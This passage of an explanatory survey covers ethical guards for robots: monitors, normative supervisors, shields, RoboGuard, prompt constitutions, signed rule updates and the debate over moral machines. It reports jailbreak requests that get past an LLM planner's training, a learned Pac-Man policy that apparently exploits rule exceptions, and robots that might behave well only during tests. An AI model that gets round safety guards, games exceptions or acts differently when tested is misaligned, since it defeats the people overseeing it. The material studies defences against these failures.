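They then changed the program so that the driver could always overrule it. The property they wanted, that the car eventually brakes or becomes safe, no longer always held, because a driver who kept accelerating in an unsafe situation could prevent the car from ever braking. AJPF could still verify the property under the assumption that drivers never do this. When the team made a simulated driver break that assumption, the car could crash. The monitor reported the violation when the driver accelerated.

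The second case study was a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover patrolling four points on Mars. AJPF ran out of memory without assumptions, but with them it finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states. One assumption was that a command to raise the rover's camera mast always succeeds. The team made the mast fail, and the monitor detected the problem when the rover went on to its next action without confirmation that the mast was up.

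In both studies, the monitor took less than a millisecond on average to process each event, and this time did not grow as the run got longer. Such a monitor would add little delay to a robot that makes one decision a second. But the monitor only reports problems. The cruise control needed another component, such as a Simplex-style safety controller, to prevent the crash, and the rover had already started its next action by the time the monitor detected the failed mast.

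Neither case study involved ethical reasoning. On the Bristol layer, a monitor could check every second that the comparisons were consistent and had no ties, even with five tasks. It would probably find few violations, since consistency follows from the arithmetic of distances. The simulation's assumptions, such as that people stop when the robot is within half a metre of them, are more likely to fail. AJPF's proofs do not use these assumptions, so engineers would have to add them to the monitor separately.

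Other roboticists have worked on what a robot should do after an assumption fails. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes a monitor that a compiler builds from the robot's task specification. The monitor uses the logic solver Z3 to test each assumption against what has just happened, and lists the false ones. An ethical layer could use such a list to change its approach. For example, if people keep walking when the robot blocks their path, the robot could call out a warning instead.

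## Ethical guards for robots run by neural networks

Bremner and colleagues could verify their decision module because it followed a short list of explicit comparisons. Many newer robots get their decisions from a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. None of those numbers corresponds to a rule such as "never hand over a drug that is missing from the chart". AJPF can check what a BDI agent does with each possible belief, but a network has no explicit beliefs or plans to check. Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic, with current techniques, to verify the inside of an arbitrary large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots.

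Robots run by language models also take instructions in ordinary sentences. Following the instruction "Bring him the bottle" can help the person or poison him, depending on what the bottle contains, which the words don't specify.

Designers tend to leave the neural network unverified and put a separate guard between it and the motors, much as the Simplex pattern guards an unverified complex controller. The guard still has to connect its rules to the robot's surroundings, and some recent designs use a second learned model for this.

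### Removing forbidden actions

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns a policy, which picks an action for every situation. In one common version, the program estimates the total future reward of each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate.

*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) presents a "normative supervisor" that removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. The team tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a character eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. After the character eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and it can eat them for 200 points each. The team added a "vegan" rule that forbids eating ghosts. This toy rule directly opposes what a policy learns from the score.

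Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3 of the maze, and a scared ghost is two cells to the north, in row 5. The supervisor takes these steps:

1. It turns the positions and the ghost's state into logical facts.
2. It adds temporary rules that connect the facts to the norm. Here, moving north counts as eating the ghost, because the ghost might move into row 4 at the same moment.
3. It passes everything to a theorem prover called SPINdle, which derives that moving north is forbidden.
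4. It deletes "north" from the list of available actions and gives the rest to the policy.

With invented estimates, the policy's choice might look like this:

| Action | Policy's estimate of future reward | Could Pac-Man eat the ghost? |
|---|---|---|
| North | 190 | Yes |
| East | 40 | No |
| South | 25 | No |
| West | 20 | No |
| Stop | 10 | No |

The policy would go north on its own, but it goes east when north is removed as an option. The supervisor needs no information about how the policy arrived at its estimates, so the same method would work if a large network produced them.

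The supervisor uses a defeasible deontic logic, in which a stronger rule or an exception can overturn a conclusion. This lets it handle duties that apply only after another duty has failed, which cause Chisholm's paradox in the simplest deontic logic. Neufeld and colleagues tested such a duty in Pac-Man. Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but if it does eat one, it must do so while standing still. They took a recorded position in which two scared ghosts had trapped Pac-Man and every available action risked eating one. In such cases, the supervisor scores each action by the number of rules it would satisfy minus the number it would defeat, and passes the best to the policy. Moving east or west would break two rules and stopping only one, so the supervisor offered "stop" as the only action.

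Over 1,000 games, a policy trained to maximise the score ate about 1,740 ghosts without the supervisor and about 43 with it. It won roughly 91% of its games either way. SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions, though its theory rarely exceeded 50 rules.

The team proved that the filter returns either a set of compliant actions or an empty list. It also proved that vegan Pac-Man lacks a compliant action only when it is between two scared ghosts in a passage or corner, or in a dead end with a scared ghost at the only way out. The team proved nothing about the learned policy. The proofs assume that the facts supplied to the filter are correct, which is reasonable in a game because the software provides exact positions.

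Even exact facts can go out of date. In a "vegetarian" version, the blue ghost was the only one Pac-Man was forbidden to eat. The logs of an early test showed that Pac-Man could still eat it without breaking the rule if both entered the power pellet's cell at the same moment, because the ghost became scared only after Pac-Man had committed to the move.

A larger weakness is that the supervisor checks one move at a time, so it lets Pac-Man walk into traps. When the team added a rule against approaching the power pellets, Pac-Man ate no ghosts, but it won only 13.9% of its games. One reason was that the policy had been trained without the rule. It kept ranking a forbidden direction first, and its second choice was sometimes to stand still, which left Pac-Man in place until a ghost caught him.

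Another test suggests that a learned policy might come to exploit exceptions. Neufeld and colleagues allowed Pac-Man to eat more ghosts once it had been forced to eat one. It then broke the rule 55 times in 1,000 games, and they think the extra rewards had taught it to enter positions where it couldn't avoid eating a ghost. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because the ordinary vegan version ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games and chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

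One response is to use the supervisor during training as well. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the theorem prover to determine when to penalize the learner, so that it learns to avoid violations itself. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) extends the technique to more kinds of norms. The prover's result for each training step follows from the rules, but the resulting policy is still learned, and a designer who changes the rules has to train it again.

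### Shields that plan ahead

An older method avoids traps by working them out in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) start from a safety rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. Their software treats these as a game in which the robot must avoid breaking the rule, whatever the environment does. It finds every state from which the robot can always prevent a violation, then builds a "shield" that forbids any action that might lead outside those states.

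Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres per second can flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second can flow out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the learner opened the valve at 94 litres, the tank could reach 100 before the valve could close. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, even though a check of the current water level alone would allow it.

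A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one afterward. The second method works even if the learner has no information about the shield, but the shield has to stay on after training because the learner may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the learner can never break the safety rule while the shield is active, however badly it has learned. They also proved that the shield forbids only actions that could lead to a violation that nothing could then prevent. Both results hold only if the model of the environment is accurate. If the pipe delivers 3 litres per second, more than the model assumes, the shield will allow the valve to open when the tank holds 93 litres, and the tank can overflow.

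Shields and supervisors have nearly opposite strengths. Engineers compute a shield before the robot starts work, so they must compute a new one to add a rule, while a supervisor can take a new rule between moves. Neufeld and colleagues also argue that the temporal logic behind shields cannot properly express what a robot ought to do after it has broken a rule. If the environment can force a violation from the start, no shield exists, but a supervisor still picks the least bad action. For a care robot, a shield would suit a rule about distance, and a supervisor would suit rules about refusals and missed doses.

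### RoboGuard

A shield or a supervisor needs rules written in logic, using terms that fit the robot's surroundings. A person can write these rules for a water tank, but not for a robot that might enter any building. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate the rules into logic for the robot's surroundings.

RoboGuard is a guard for robots whose planner is a language model that issues commands such as goto(kitchen). Before the robot goes into service, a designer gives RoboGuard a description of the available commands and some general rules in English. In the tests, the rules were to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

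RoboGuard operates in two stages while the robot works. First, a language model separate from the planner receives the rules and the robot's current map, which lists places, objects and the connections between them. It reasons through the rules one at a time and writes constraints for that scene in temporal logic. Ordinary software then turns the constraints into a small state machine and runs the proposed plan through it.

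Suppose the map contains a corridor, a ward and a fire exit, and someone asks the robot to wait at the fire exit during an alarm. The first stage might turn "do not harm anyone" into this constraint:

□¬goto(fire_exit)

The planner proposes goto(corridor) followed by goto(fire_exit). The state machine starts in a safe state and stays there after the first command, but leaves it after the second, so RoboGuard rejects the plan. The constraint is rather broad, since it would also stop the robot from going to the exit to hold the door open.

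Ravichandran and colleagues say that RoboGuard follows the planner's proposal as far as the constraints allow. But the algorithm in their paper either accepts the whole plan or discards it and uses only the constraints.

The first-stage model never receives the user's words, so a person who talks the planner into a harmful plan has not talked to the guard. This matters because carefully worded requests can get a language model to ignore the limits its makers trained into it. Most of the team's tests used such requests, and they measured how often the robot ended up with a harmful plan:

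| Request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful, worded to get past the planner's training | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| The same, by an attacker with access to the guard's internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |

The robot still completed every safe task. These tests used simulated maps, with 210 trials for each kind of request, so 5.2% is about 11 harmful plans.

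The team also tested RoboGuard on a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal. In 35 trials, requests worded to get past the planner's training succeeded every time without the guard and never with it. The team attributes the difference from its simulated results to the harder scenes it could build in simulation. The sample is also small, and a guard that failed 2.3% of the time would get through 35 independent trials without a failure about 44% of the time.

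The proof covers only the second stage. It shows that this stage always produces a plan that satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposes. The planner and the model that writes the constraints are both learned, and the tests used versions of GPT-4o for both. If the first stage omits the constraint on the fire exit, the robot can block the exit even though the proof still holds.

The failures did come from the first stage. In some scenes, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of tests, the share of harmful plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the team made the model write constraints without first reasoning step by step, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random.

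RoboGuard's protection also depends on the accuracy of its map. In one trial on the real robot, the user asked it to find a person and collide with them. The map initially contained no people, so RoboGuard imposed no constraint and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a constraint and stopped the approach. It would not have protected a person whom the robot failed to detect. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would cause safety failures, and that temporal logic may not suit cases where the robot's physical dynamics are critical.

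### The neuro-symbolic governor

*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, from March 2026, borrows the name of Arkin's module for a much simpler one. "Neuro-symbolic" means that it is supposed to combine a neural network with explicit logic. The network is DistilBERT, a small language model, which its designers trained further on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. It receives a description of the robot's task in words and returns p, the probability that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

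R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V

U is the model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability of the more likely label. V is the variance of the two probabilities. If R is below a threshold τ, the robot carries out the task. Otherwise it moves its arm to a safe position. The paper does not give the value of τ.

Using the sample variance, the formula gives these scores:

| p | 0.6p | 0.2U | 0.2V | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
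| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.064 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.064 | 0.624 |

With only two labels, the last two terms, U and V, are both determined by p. One rises as the other falls, because the variance is highest when the model is most certain. R also rises whenever p rises, so any threshold on R is equivalent to some threshold on p, and the governor makes the same decisions as a plain cutoff on the classifier's output.

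The symbolic half is just the comparison with τ, and the learned classifier does everything that requires judgement. The paper lists "formal compliance conditions" among its contributions, but it states no logical rules and proves nothing about the robot's behaviour.

The classifier is not very accurate. It was right about 73% of the time on 2,782 examples held back from training. Its error on these examples roughly tripled during training while its error on the training examples kept falling, a sign that it was memorising. It wrongly flagged 324 acceptable actions and missed 419 unacceptable ones, almost a third of the unacceptable total. A conservative safety filter would produce more false alarms than misses, yet the paper presents these results as consistent with one. A lower threshold for flagging actions could correct this, but the robot would stop more often.

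The robot tests used simulated task descriptions for a robot arm, and the paper leaves trials on physical robots to future work. The governor receives only the description, so "give the patient the bottle" gets the same score whichever bottle the robot is holding. Its designers intend it to judge the intention behind a task and to leave physical hazards to other controllers. This division is sensible, but many harms in hospitals come from well-intended mistakes, such as giving a patient the wrong bottle.

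### Constitutions in the prompt

Developers can also give the rules to the robot's own model instead of using a guard. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed Asimov's laws as impossible to program because they were in English. Language models have removed that obstacle. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, place a list of rules in plain language, which they call a "constitution", at the start of the model's prompt.

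In one approach, models write most of the rules. The process starts with an ordinary photograph of a home or office. A model suggests a change that would make the scene risky, such as a small child standing next to the robot, and an image generator adds it. The model then describes instructions that would be harmful in the new scene and writes rules against following them. Other software combines thousands of these rules into a constitution.

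In another process, a model invents a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule, and repeats this until it finds no more such cases. For example, Asimov's first law, applied literally, could stop a robot surgeon from operating, since surgery injures the patient. An amendment therefore replaces the absolute ban on harm with a requirement to minimise it.

The team built the ASIMOV benchmark from such images, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. It tests whether a model can judge if an instruction is undesirable in its context. For example, picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing the dining table. In the March 2025 results, the best combination of model and constitution agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than models with no constitution or a human-written one. Amending one generated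 constitution raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%.

The best system still disagreed with people on about one question in six. But a constitution can cover cases that nobody would think to put into logic, such as leaving a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. People can also read and change it, which they cannot do with a network's internal numbers.

A constitution of this kind is neither separate nor protected. The same network processes the rules and the request, and there is no proof that it will follow the rules. RoboGuard's rules are also in English, but a different model applies them, and software backed by a proof enforces the result. Sermanet and colleagues agree that a constitution is not enough outside a secure system. They sketch a physically independent "safety brain" that would check each instruction from the robot's "main brain" before it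 reached the body. They built only a secondary check of instructions against the constitution. The full safety brain would make the constitution separate, and perhaps protected, but a learned model would still decide whether each instruction was allowed.

### Formal Raising

Drechsler and Plump's proposal of October 2026, Formal Raising, would build ethical verification into the model's development. They say they do not want "another post-hoc governor". The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that people might build a childlike machine and educate it instead of programming an adult mind. A recent proposal called "model raising" applies this to language models by teaching values alongside knowledge from the start of training. Drechsler and Plump add rules that software can check.

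In one example for a small ranking program, an attacker asks for someone's location. Telling the truth would endanger a life, which breaks a rule with priority 100, while lying would break the truthfulness rule, which has priority 50. The program ranks the lie as the better option without needing a written exception for lies that save lives, and it still records the lie as a violation.

During development, engineers could turn verdicts like this one into labelled training examples, or build the rules into the quantity that training optimises. The program could also reject proposed actions and feed the reasons back into later training. When two actions tie, a human teacher could decide the case or add a rule.

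Drechsler and Plump also want rules about sequences of events, since many duties concern order and timing. For example, permission must come before a dangerous action, and help must arrive within a set number of steps after the system detects a threat to life. They suggest that a language model could draft such rules from policy documents, provided that experts approve them and any guarantee is based only on the formal versions.

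The program that compares actions exists, and the paper works through examples with it, but the training loop is so far only an outline. It is also unclear how reliably a trained model would follow the rules. Drechsler and Plump point out that a statistical objective can strongly discourage an action without ruling it out, and they call preserving the exact force of a strict rule during learning an open challenge. A model trained this way would probably still need its actions checked before the robot carried them out.

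That check would need a description of each action in the program's own terms. One of the rules forbids manipulation, so if a care robot tells a patient, "Your daughter will be upset unless you take your medicine," the program has to receive a yes or no on whether this is manipulative. It cannot determine this itself, and Drechsler and Plump accept that a wrong answer leads to a formally correct but inappropriate decision. For sentences in ordinary language, another learned model would almost certainly supply the answer.

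## Protection against makers, owners and intruders

RoboGuard and similar guards restrain a robot only while they remain installed and their rules remain unchanged. A verified kernel can stop the robot's planner from interfering with a guard, but it offers much less protection against the company that supplies the software, the owner who decides what to install, or an intruder with a stolen password. An ethics module might even make a robot more dangerous if someone wants to misuse it.

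### Knowledge that helps and harms

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, found that people could easily turn an ethical robot's machinery to competitive or harmful ends. They were not surprised, because to protect someone, a robot has to predict what the person will do, how they will respond to the robot and which outcomes would be bad for them. Eventually, they think, it will also need a basic understanding of people's weaknesses, preferences, desires and emotions. The same abilities are just as useful for exploiting the person, so on this argument, robots that get better at helping people could also do more harm. For example, a care robot that has learned that a patient with dementia trusts its advice could use that trust to get her to sign away her savings, just as it could use it to get her to drink enough water.

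The experiment is weak evidence of how easy this would be elsewhere. Vanderelst and Winfield had full access to the software, the robot had only five possible actions, and a second robot stood in for the person and always followed the first robot's suggestions. Real people often ignore machines, and an attacker would have to break in first. But the argument hardly depends on the experiment, since it applies to any robot with a good model of people.

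Vanderelst and Winfield's claim that robots with explicit ethics are "uniquely vulnerable" is more doubtful. They accept that hackers can attack other robots too, but think those would be much harder to turn into weapons, because a few rules control an ethical robot's behaviour. This was more plausible in 2018. Robots run by language models now come with extensive knowledge of people, whether or not anyone adds an ethics module. The RoboGuard tests showed that a carefully worded request is often enough to make such a robot cause harm, without any change to its rules. Driverless cars also have to predict where pedestrians will go in order to avoid them. Adding a module that only vetoes actions to such machines gives an attacker little more to use. The argument applies better to the Bristol ethical layer, which adds its own model of people and can start actions.

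In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen et al., 2019), Winfield calls the robot's short set of rules a "single point of vulnerability". Keeping the rules together also leaves only one place to defend, which is much of the reason for having a separate module.

### Makers, settings and hackers

Vanderelst and Winfield describe three risks. The first is that an unscrupulous manufacturer might build in subtle unethical behaviour to exploit vulnerable users or gain a market advantage. They compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which cars' software detected official tests and reduced emissions only during them. They see no technical way to prevent such conduct and rely on standards and the manufacturer's fear of being found out. For example, a care robot might promote its maker's vitamins whenever a patient sounded lonely without breaking any of its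 own rules, because the maker wrote them.

The second risk is that a user or support engineer might choose harmful ethics settings, by mistake or on purpose. Vanderelst and Winfield therefore recommend hard-coded rules that neither can access. A few months earlier, Charisi and colleagues, including Winfield, had suggested that users of care robots might choose how much privacy they want, or pick from a few preset options. They thought the settings of driverless cars might instead be fixed by law.

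The two positions are compatible if the adjustable settings stay within fixed limits. In the joint paper with Winfield, Adam Poulsen describes an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering and speed. If the user is about to hit someone, the wheelchair locks the user out and returns to autonomous mode. It can enforce this limit because it can measure distance. Privacy settings are harder to limit in this way, since a patient who lets the robot record everything also makes that choice for her visitors.

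Vanderelst and Winfield consider hacking the most serious risk. In their worst case, an intruder changes the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turns the cars into weapons.

People can also corrupt a robot's behaviour without breaking in. Charisi and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Microsoft took it offline 16 hours after its 2016 launch because users had trained it to make morally questionable statements. Charisi and colleagues also imagine children who discover that driverless cars slow down for them and make a game of it, until annoyed passengers get the safeguard disabled. In this second case, owners rather than intruders remove a working rule because it is inconvenient, much as the healthcare company in the 2084 story removed its robots' ethical regulation to save money.

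### Checking the rules with a server

Vanderelst and Winfield suggest guarding against hackers with strong encryption, or by having the robot connect to a secure server to authenticate its rules. If authentication fails, the robot disables its explicit ethical behaviour and keeps operating.

This makes sense if corrupted ethics are worse than none, as their misuse argument implies. But the terrorists in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's story want a military robot without its ethical controls, and under this scheme they could get one by cutting the network connection. A designer could choose a different response to a failed check:

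| If the check fails, the robot... | What an intruder gains by blocking the server | What an ordinary outage costs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without its ethics module | A robot with no ethical checks | Ethical checks, perhaps without anyone noticing |
| Stops completely | The power to disable every robot | Patients go without care |
| Uses a stored copy of the last approved rules for a day, then does only low-risk tasks | A delay in corrections, then a less useful robot | Reduced service after a day |

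The third response seems best for a care robot, provided that the intruder cannot overwrite the stored copy. The check also needs protection, because an intruder who controls the software that performs it can skip it. Secure boot and remote attestation help protect that software. Vanderelst and Winfield doubted that either encryption or a server would deter the most determined hackers, especially those prepared to steal keys. They concluded that engineering alone could not guarantee the security of ethical robots, and that regulators and legislators would have to help.

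Another drawback of encryption is that it hides a robot's ethical rules from anyone without the key. Charisi and colleagues want the rules to be protected from hackers but readable by regulators, perhaps in a standard "Ethics Markup Language". A digital signature suits this purpose better because it leaves the rules readable and reveals any alteration.

### Who holds the keys

A robot that uses signed updates accepts new rules only if they carry a valid signature. It also has to check the version number, because otherwise an intruder could reinstall an old set of rules that has a valid signature but a known flaw. A maker who holds the only signing key can change the robot's ethics at will, and so can anyone who steals the key.

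Several parties can share this power, as in Arkin's two-key rule. Suppose n parties each hold a key and the robot requires k signatures. An intruder then has to steal k keys, but the loss of n − k + 1 keys makes every future update impossible. Take three key holders: the maker, a regulator and a patients' organisation. If each key independently has a 5% chance of theft and a 5% chance of loss during the robot's working life, the risks are:

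| Signatures required | An intruder can approve an update | Nobody can approve an update any more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Requiring two of three signatures is a sensible compromise with these invented figures, but the three keys are probably less independent than assumed. If all three parties use the same device to store their keys, one flaw in it could expose every key. The scheme also protects patients from a bad maker only if the other two parties understand what they are signing. The maker could still leave a hidden way around the signature check, the kind of "trap door" that worried James Anderson's panel in 1972.

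An owner who cannot forge an update may still be able to refuse one, and could run a robot with dangerous rules for years. Designers could make the rules expire, so that the robot stops doing risky work until someone installs a newer version. If the maker went bankrupt, however, its customers' robots would gradually stop working.

### Correcting a locked mistake

Hard-coding the rules also prevents people from correcting them. Charisi and colleagues expect accident investigators to recommend upgrades to a robot's ethics so that the same accident does not happen again.

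Suppose 10,000 care robots treat a blank chart as permission to hand over any drug, and together they make ten wrong handovers a day. If the rules are on a read-only chip and technicians replace the chips at a steady rate over 180 days, the robots will make about 900 more wrong handovers. An update that reaches the fleet at a steady rate over two days would reduce this to about ten. But an intruder who could sign updates would reach all 10,000 robots just as quickly.

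Making restrictions easier to add than to remove could ease the conflict. In Arkin's similar design, one person can stop the robot from firing, but overriding a refusal takes two. Holding fire is usually safe for bystanders, but refusing to act can be dangerous in a hospital or a home. Dennis's smart home endangered its residents by refusing to turn on the lights during a fire, and someone able to add restrictions quickly could cause the same failure. An emergency power over a care robot might be better limited to making it refer certain decisions to a nurse.

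### Certification and the ethical black box

Independent certification is the main defence against a dishonest maker. In the joint paper, Winfield says that if moral machines became practical, they should face tougher verification than other robots before certification and closer oversight in use. The Volkswagen case suggests that certifiers should read the code as well as run tests, because a robot might detect a familiar test and behave well only during it. Certifiers would also have to check that the robots on sale run the approved version. Every correction creates a new version to certify, so thorough certification slows the correction of mistakes.

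If these defences fail, investigators need to find out what happened. In 2017 Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard. The box keeps timestamped records of sensor readings, commands to the motors and their actual positions, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them.

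The box cannot stop the robot from doing anything, because data flows only from the robot to the box and the box must not affect the robot's operation. Winfield and colleagues would like robots to use the records to answer questions such as "Why did you just do that?", but acknowledge that this would break the one-way rule, because the robot would have to read data from the box. A maker or owner might still behave better knowing that investigators will read the records.

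The 2022 draft would not give investigators much protection against tampering:

- The field for the robot's decision and the reason for it is optional, so a maker can leave out the most useful information.
- Each record ends with a non-cryptographic checksum. This can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record can calculate a matching checksum.
- When the box is full, it overwrites the oldest records. If it held 10,000 records and wrote one a second, it would cover less than three hours, so an owner could erase an incident by leaving the robot running.

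Signed records, with copies stored by an independent body, would largely solve the last two problems. They would also create a privacy problem, since the records can include sound and pictures from a patient's bedroom.

### What standards and law require

BS 8611, a British standard published in 2016, is a guide to the ethical design of robots. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes it as almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. It lists 20 ethical hazards and risks in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) cites it as a standard that offers guidelines rather than explicit requirements. A company can therefore follow BS 8611 without building an ethics module, let alone locking one. The international standard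 ISO 13482 sets requirements for personal care robots and covers hazards such as incorrect autonomous decisions, but it concerns safety, not ethics.

IEEE 7001, from 2021, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for groups such as users, safety certifiers and accident investigators, so claims of transparency can be tested. But a very transparent robot could still have rules that anyone can rewrite.

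The European Union's machinery regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, is binding law. As adopted and later corrected, it applies from 20 January 2027. Several of its requirements are close to what a protected ethics module needs:

- Makers must identify the software and data that are critical to meeting the regulation's health and safety requirements, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption.
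- The machine must collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate interventions in its software.
- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard.
- The machine must be able to keep a log of interventions and of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload.
- If an autonomous machine has "self-evolving" behaviour, it must record data about its safety-related decisions, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

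The last requirement rules out a permanently locked module in such machines. The duty to withstand attacks by third parties presumably does not cover attacks by the maker. The log, like the ethical black box, helps people discover tampering after it has happened.

These duties concern health and safety, so they cover an ethical rule only if the machine relies on it to meet a health or safety requirement. A rule to stay half a metre from people would probably qualify. Rules about deception, privacy or a patient's right to refuse medicine mostly would not, although the regulation addresses psychological stress from interacting with a machine. The regulation excludes weapons and aircraft, so it would not cover Arkin's governor or the Ethan aircraft.

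Another provision requires an independent body to assess certain safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. These might include some learned guards, but would not include a fixed list of hand-written rules. Under a further provision, a company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the legal duties of its manufacturer, so a hospital that removed a safety-critical ethics module might become responsible for the robot's compliance.

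### The case against moral machines

A more basic objection is that nobody should build these robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examine and reject six reasons that researchers give for building artificial moral agents. They define such an agent as a robot that reasons morally, without real-time human input, about more than safety and security. Most ethics modules in the literature would meet this definition, but a monitor that only keeps a robot away from people would not.

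They argue that ordinary safety features are enough to prevent harm. Lift doors have sensors and lawnmowers have guards, and nobody thinks either needs moral reasoning. They also worry that calling a robot "moral" encourages people to believe it cares about them, so they would call these machines "safe robots" instead.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that safety is not enough in three kinds of cases. A safe robot might never push anyone into a river, but it would also let someone drown who had fallen in. A robotic triage nurse might have to decide which patient receives a scarce medicine. And safety can conflict with other values, as when a patient refuses a drug. The philosopher Fabio Fossa, one of Winfield's co-authors, gives a similar example in which a patient of sound mind decides to stop eating, but her robot carer continues to feed her safely.

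These cases show that a safe robot can still act wrongly, but they don't show that the robot should do the moral reasoning. Formosa and Ryan limit their claim to cases where a human decision would be too slow, impractical or unnecessary. When a patient refuses a pill, there is usually time to call a nurse, and the Andersons' medication robot can already notify an overseer. Formosa and Ryan's argument is strongest in emergencies that last only seconds, such as a fall or a car crash.

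Researchers also claim that moral machines are inevitable, because robots increasingly work in hospitals and other morally charged places. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine can work in such a place without having a moral role. For example, Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, only advises the human operator, who makes the decision. Fossa objects that Corti is not autonomous. He argues that fully automating a task that requires moral judgement from a person, such as driving, passes that judgement to the machine, even if nobody designed it to make such judgements.

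Another supposed benefit is that a moral robot could refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that designers know what it should refuse. Suppose an elderly man at home asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine. The replies disagree:

- The philosopher Erica Neely, another of Winfield's co-authors, says that a robot responsible for his health should probably refuse, while one that simply fetches things should bring the wine. If he were receiving palliative care, the first robot might bring it too.
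- The Andersons say that the robot should refuse and contact his doctor if the doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking.
- Formosa and Ryan think a relative should usually bring the wine, out of respect for his choice, and that a robot able to weigh such considerations is better than one that cannot.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the robot's job and the man's health. The disagreement still supports the critics, because someone would have to turn one of these answers into a rule. If that rule is then locked, whoever holds the keys decides the question for every patient.

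Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also fear that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. Poulsen compares this to Socrates' worry that writing would make people forgetful. Formosa and Ryan take the fear more seriously, but see it as a reason to be careful about which decisions people hand over. They answer nine objections to moral machines, none of them about hacking or tampering, so they don't address Vanderelst and Winfield's main concern.

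The critics want a moratorium on the sale of robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Winfield agreed in 2019 that moral machines were not inevitable, but he thought the moratorium was premature because only a few laboratory prototypes existed and nobody had begun to develop a commercial version. Research has continued since then. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), for example, aims to add a learned theory of moral reasons to reinforcement learning.

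A moratorium would also be hard to enforce, because a company could give a robot's language model a written constitution and sell the robot as a "safe robot", the name van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend.
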